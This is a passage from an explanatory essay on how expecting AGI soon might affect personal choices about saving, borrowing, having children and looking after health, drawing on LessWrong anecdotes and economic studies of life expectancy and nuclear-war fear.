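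Saving too little harms most people more than saving too much, because poverty in old age is worse than a few cheaper holidays. This favours reducing savings by only a fraction, if at all, and reviewing the decision every year or two.

Where people keep their savings can matter as much as how much they save. One LessWrong contributor put less into a US retirement account that would stay locked for almost 40 years and more into investments available sooner. The money is then useful in more possible futures, but the saver may lose tax relief or an employer's contributions. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, a 5% hazard would take about 20 years to cancel that advantage, with r and ρ as before.

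Another contributor suggested borrowing against the future with a mortgage or other loan, but said this was not financial advice. Borrowing to spend is the hardest of these choices to undo. If AGI doesn't arrive and the debt is neither repaid nor cancelled, $20,000 borrowed at 6% above inflation grows to about $64,000 in today's money after 20 years.

Shares in AI companies may be unreliable insurance against losing a job to AI. Chow and colleagues point out that the company that builds AGI may not be publicly traded, a government may take its profits, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future earnings. These shares can also lose value while AI itself is improving quickly, as chip stocks recently did. A broad fund depends less on picking the winning company. One LessWrong contributor holds such a fund in case AI goes well but the state provides little.

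### How people behave when they expect a shorter future

Research on health supports the rule's basic logic. The review by Chow and colleagues includes a study of Malawi, where people responded to a new AIDS treatment that raised life expectancy by saving more and spending more on education. In a separate experiment there, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

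Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, because the danger was shared and its probability was unknown. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod analysed a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and found that lower fear of war went with higher saving. The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues states this result backwards, apparently by mistake. Slemrod also compared 19 wealthy countries in the 1980s and found signs that people saved less where they thought war more likely.

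These nuclear studies show only correlations. Anxious people may save less for other reasons, and countries differ in many ways besides their fear of war. AGI differs from nuclear war and disease in that some of its possible outcomes make savings more valuable, so people who expect AGI might vary more in their reactions than people who feared a nuclear war.

### Children

In the LessWrong thread, people describe their own decisions about family and health as well as money. Most seem to have written around 2022. The contributors were self-selected, and people who changed nothing had less reason to reply, so the thread shows some of the ways people react but not how common each one is.

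One contributor was reconsidering plans to have children and thought they would more likely devote their time to children already in their life. A recently qualified doctor in India still intended to marry and have children. The doctor expected that the children would probably not live past childhood, but thought a short life could still be worth living. A parent of young daughters often wondered which careers would last, but didn't act on this and encouraged the girls to pursue what they liked.

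The doctor and the first contributor may disagree more about ethics than about AI. A forecast can give the chance that a child born in 2028 reaches adulthood, but would-be parents still have to decide how high that chance must be for them to have the child. Among those who put the risk of catastrophe over the next 20 years at 15%, some will find it acceptable and others won't.

A couple in their twenties can postpone having a child for two years, while they wait for better evidence about AGI, and lose little, but a couple in their late thirties may lose the chance altogether. Freezing eggs or embryos keeps the option open for longer, but it is expensive and doesn't guarantee a birth. AGI might bring better fertility treatment, but a couple who rely on this will have no remedy if AGI comes late.

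Having a child can't be undone. Parents will have a child to protect if AGI leads to catastrophe, and another person to support on their savings if it causes mass unemployment. But if AGI comes late or goes well, people who wanted children and decided against having them because of a forecast will have made one of the largest mistakes discussed in this section. Anyone who would want a child if AI did not exist should therefore demand much stronger evidence before deciding against it than before cutting a pension contribution.

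### Health

A LessWrong contributor who ground their teeth at night decided against a mouth guard because they expected AGI soon. The guard was uncomfortable, and the worst damage to their teeth was years away. They also stopped thinking much about long-term health and worried less about dying from Covid or in a car crash, because they now expected less from the future.

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and dental damage stops mattering afterwards, either because medicine can repair it or because nobody is left to suffer from it. Damage that would appear in 15 years then has a 21% chance of still mattering, so the benefit of preventing it must be nearly five times the discomfort of wearing the guard. For damage that would appear in five years, the chance is 59%. This contributor's teeth had already begun to wear, which weakens the case for skipping the guard. Another user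 suggested a less demanding solution, a device that needs wearing only once every week or two after the first week.

Future medicine might restore a worn tooth, but it can't help someone who died before it arrived. A person who thinks AGI will probably go well, and might lead to cures for most diseases, therefore has more reason than other people to wear a seat belt and treat high blood pressure. Only someone who expects a catastrophe has less reason to avoid such risks, and ignoring them could shorten that person's life by decades if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

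Many healthy habits also bring benefits quickly. The contributor who had given up on long-term health tried eating worse but soon changed course, because too much unhealthy food made them feel bad physically and mentally. Exercise, sleep and treatment for pain also help early enough to be worthwhile on a three-year timeline. The best things to postpone are elective procedures with a long recovery, a distant benefit and no harm from waiting. A doctor can say whether a particular condition will get worse in the meantime.

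### Living with a short timeline

Contributors to the LessWrong thread reported both good and bad emotional effects. One estimated being about 30% more anxious than before. Another said that short timelines had greatly improved their mental health, because they had previously dreaded a slow decline into old age. A third found it relaxing to stop caring about long-term political issues.

Several people used the forecast as a reason to do things they had been putting off. One got back together with a partner of about ten years, another asked out people they had feelings for, and a third planned a long-delayed trip to Thailand. A reclusive contributor who had wanted to leave their parents' house later reported staying on a friend's organic farm and feeling healthier, though with less time to think. Seeing family and repairing relationships are good choices on almost any timeline, even if AGI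 is 40 years away.

Quitting a job, cutting off friends who don't share the forecast or spending everything on experiences is much harder to reverse. Someone who wants to do any of these soon after reading an alarming report can wait a few months without losing much. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by years in both directions between 2025 and 2026, so a decision that seems right only under the latest forecast may not seem right for long.

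Anxiety that disrupts sleep, work or relationships is worth treating whether or not the forecast behind it is accurate. Therapy and medication often start to help within weeks or a few months, soon enough to be worthwhile even on the shortest timelines.
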